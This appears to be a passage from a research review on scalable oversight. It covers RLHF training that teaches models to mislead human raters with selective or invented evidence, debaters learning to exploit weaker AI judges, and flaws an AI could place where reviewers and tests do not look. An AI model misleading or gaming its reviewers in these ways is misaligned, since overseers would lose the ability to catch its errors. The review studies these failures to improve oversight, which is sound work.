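Panels of AI judges have similar problems. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that expanding AI panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve their accuracy. When three copies of the same model discussed a question, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. In panels made up of different models, lone judges abandoned the right answer 18.7% of the time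 and switched to it 25.8% of the time.

### When approval becomes a training signal

A missed error in a radiology report affects one patient. A missed error in training can affect everything the model produces afterwards.

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of outputs. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjusts the main model to score well with the reward model. This process rewards the main model for producing outputs that people approve of, which may not be correct.

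If reviewers catch a share H of wrong outputs and reject a share F of correct ones, the advantage of being right is:

P(approved if right) − P(approved if wrong) = (1 − F) − (1 − H) = H − F

If reading the output first lowers reviewers' detection of errors from 60% to 35% while false alarms stay at 5%, the gap in acceptance rates between correct and incorrect outputs falls from 55 percentage points to 30. This weakens the model's incentive to be correct relative to its incentive to look correct, but doesn't remove it.

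Training will also remove some errors faster than others. In the trial of emergency discharge summaries, doctors caught 82% of unsupported statements and 27% of wrongly expanded abbreviations. If a model makes 100 errors of each kind, and each round of training removes the share that reviewers catch, about 3 unsupported statements and 53 wrong expansions remain after two rounds. The total falls from 200 to 56, but equally careful reviewers would now catch about 30% of the errors, down from about 55%, because most of the remaining errors are the kind they tend to miss.

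Edited drafts can cause the same problem if a developer uses them as training examples, because the next model learns to imitate any error the reviewer leaves in place.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this risk in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten minutes for each program. The training increased the share of outputs that people approved, but hardly increased the share that were correct.

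| Wrong outputs that people approved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The people checking programs typically wrote two or three simple tests for each. After training, the model produced faulty programs that passed those tests, were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. It also supported its wrong answers about stories with selective or invented evidence.

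Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not see the story at all. The main model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to make its answers sound convincing.

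When Chandna and colleagues used the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. The problem also did not return when they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, so the shortened stories alone may not explain the original result. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human judgements. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but think the original study exaggerates the effect.

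The flawed set-up may still resemble one important case, where a task is beyond the model's ability. There too, the model cannot learn to be right, and reviewers who find the task equally hard cannot tell whether it is. Wen's percentages do not reliably indicate how often this happens, but they show what people may approve when it does.

### Errors placed where reviewers do not look

Training can leave errors in places that reviewers neglect, even if the AI does not aim to hide them. An AI system that did aim to get a flaw past its reviewers could put it in code that the required tests do not cover, or leave out a fact that the reader has no reason to expect.

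An average detection rate would then overstate the protection that review provides. Doctors caught about 55% of the two kinds of error in the discharge summaries on average, but a system that could predict which kind they tend to miss would make only that kind, and 73% of its errors would get through. Tests with seeded errors would overstate the protection in the same way unless the people planting the errors also looked for the kinds reviewers are most likely to miss.

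Chan and colleagues propose that an AI company test its oversight by instructing an AI system to sabotage the company's research and checking whether its normal oversight detects the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this mainly tests automated monitoring, so the test would have to include human reviewers to measure how well they do.

### Critics and debate

A second AI system can act as a critic by flagging possible errors in the first one's work for the reviewer. When the critic flags a missing finding, the reviewer doesn't need to do an open-ended search for it, but AI systems that evaluate clinical notes often miss omissions.

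The evidence on AI critics is mixed. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study of CriticGPT, an AI system that points out bugs in code. People performed better with CriticGPT than without it, but no better than CriticGPT alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise. Whether critics keep up will depend on whether their ability grows as fast as the difficulty of criticising the work.

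In debate, the judge hears two opposing cases. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for one answer. Someone who signs off an AI draft is in much the same position as a consultancy judge, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes the same similarity for people deciding whether to accept a model's answer. It reports that judges in earlier experiments were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. In human consultancies, many mistakes occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

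Carro and colleagues tested debate with people who had no expertise in the subject. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would score, and its final score may be no better than guessing. The percentages imply that the group had about 92 participants, so the 95% confidence interval for its final score runs from about 47% to 67%. With a sample this small, chance could also explain the difference between the final scores of the debate and consultancy groups.

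Combining the judges' independent votes after the debate, with more weight given to confident judges, produced the best results and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges added nothing. Voting could help here because individual judges were right more often than not after reading the debate. It would not help reviewers who each caught only 30% of errors.

Debate did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. These judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate gave them less new information.

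Human judges who read both sides of a debate can still focus on the wrong detail and miss the decisive evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a mystery about a missing necklace in which many judges concentrated on a colonel's large pockets and overlooked heel marks that pointed to the answer. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but some mysteries were so hard that this helped only a little.

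*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weaker judge can verify. The judge then has a smaller job and less persuasion to resist. The more promising remedies for draft sign-off work in much the same way.

Developers can also use debate in training. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less exploitation with debate than with ordinary AI feedback. One version of its instructions told the judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without a full proof. Under such a rule, debaters can't hide a flaw behind an impressive reference, because the judge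 no longer has to know whether the reference is real.

### Human and AI errors still differ

People can correct AI only if they are right on some of the questions it gets wrong. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. If someone could always tell which of the two to believe, accuracy would rise from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

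Unaided people also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than a second AI, Gemini, did on seven of the eight sets of questions, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall. People's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's did with Gemini's (0.60). On one group of robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted.

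Nobody has yet found a reliable way to use this difference. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, models and confidence measures for deciding whether to use the human or the AI answer. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than always using the better source.

The difference between human and AI errors may also shrink as models improve. In the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. That figure comes from different questions and a different model, so it is not evidence of a trend. Human answers are worth collecting only while they remain independent, and showing people the AI's answer first seems to reduce that independence.

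### Checking what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different safeguard for AI companies, which they call comprehension audits. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or code and ask the people responsible to explain, at short notice and without help from AI, how it works, why they designed it that way and what the results showed. If nobody could answer adequately, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until someone understood it.

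The audits rely on sampling. If the responsible people would fail on a share f of projects, the chance that n randomly chosen audits reveal at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 25% of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, it takes 90. Random audits are therefore better for detecting that an organisation no longer understands much of its own work than for finding one neglected project.

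Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of weaker review in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose 183%. Over the same period, human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Reviewers therefore seem to have written about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code.

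Fewer comments per line could mean less attention from reviewers, cleaner code, or more use of automated checks. Among changes without signs of AI use, the share that received a formal human review stayed at about 80%. A company that tracked only this share would not notice that reviewers were leaving fewer comments per line.

No AI company has tried a comprehension audit, so nobody knows how well auditors can tell understanding from last-minute preparation. The audits would also miss many ordinary errors. A radiologist who signs a report that wrongly describes an effusion could probably explain every line of it. An audit could identify people who approve work without understanding it, but measuring what careful people overlook would still require seeded errors.

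### What the evidence from doctors can show

The medical studies make Shi's results more believable. When experienced mammogram readers used an AI, they found 45% fewer of the cancers it had failed to mark than when they read without it. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, Shi's raters gave 44% fewer right answers with its help than without. The close match is partly luck, because both figures depend on which cases the researchers chose. But the mammogram study compared the same experts with and without AI, so it does not share the main weakness of Shi's study. Inexperience and low pay therefore cannot fully explain the pattern.

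The size of the effect is harder to generalize from medicine to AI oversight. Doctors are accountable for real patients, and they usually have an original scan or message to consult. A person overseeing an AI research agent may have only the agent's own account of what it did, in which case the draft and the evidence come from the same source. On the other hand, a programmer can run an agent's code repeatedly under different conditions, which a doctor cannot do with a patient's treatment.

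Radiologists also know how to do the task without AI. They can read the scan before seeing the AI's draft, and a hospital can measure how the draft affects their judgment by comparing their readings before and after they see it. This safeguard doesn't work when reviewers can't do the task themselves. People who do not know surgery or Lojban have no initial opinion of their own, and in Recchia's experiment even 20 minutes of research per question was not enough for them to form one.

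The drafts in the radiology studies contained errors that researchers had planted or that the software had made by accident. None came from a system that had learned through training what radiologists tend to overlook. Detection rates would probably be lower for an AI system that training had rewarded for getting past its reviewers, and lower still for one that was trying to.

Measuring what share of errors reviewers catch is also harder outside medicine. A biopsy or a later scan can often establish whether a radiologist missed a cancer. When AI produces research that no expert can fully check, nobody may know which results are wrong, so researchers can test reviewers only on problems with known answers. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether an oversight method keeps working as the problems get harder and the model gets better, and whether it beats accepting the model's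 answer.
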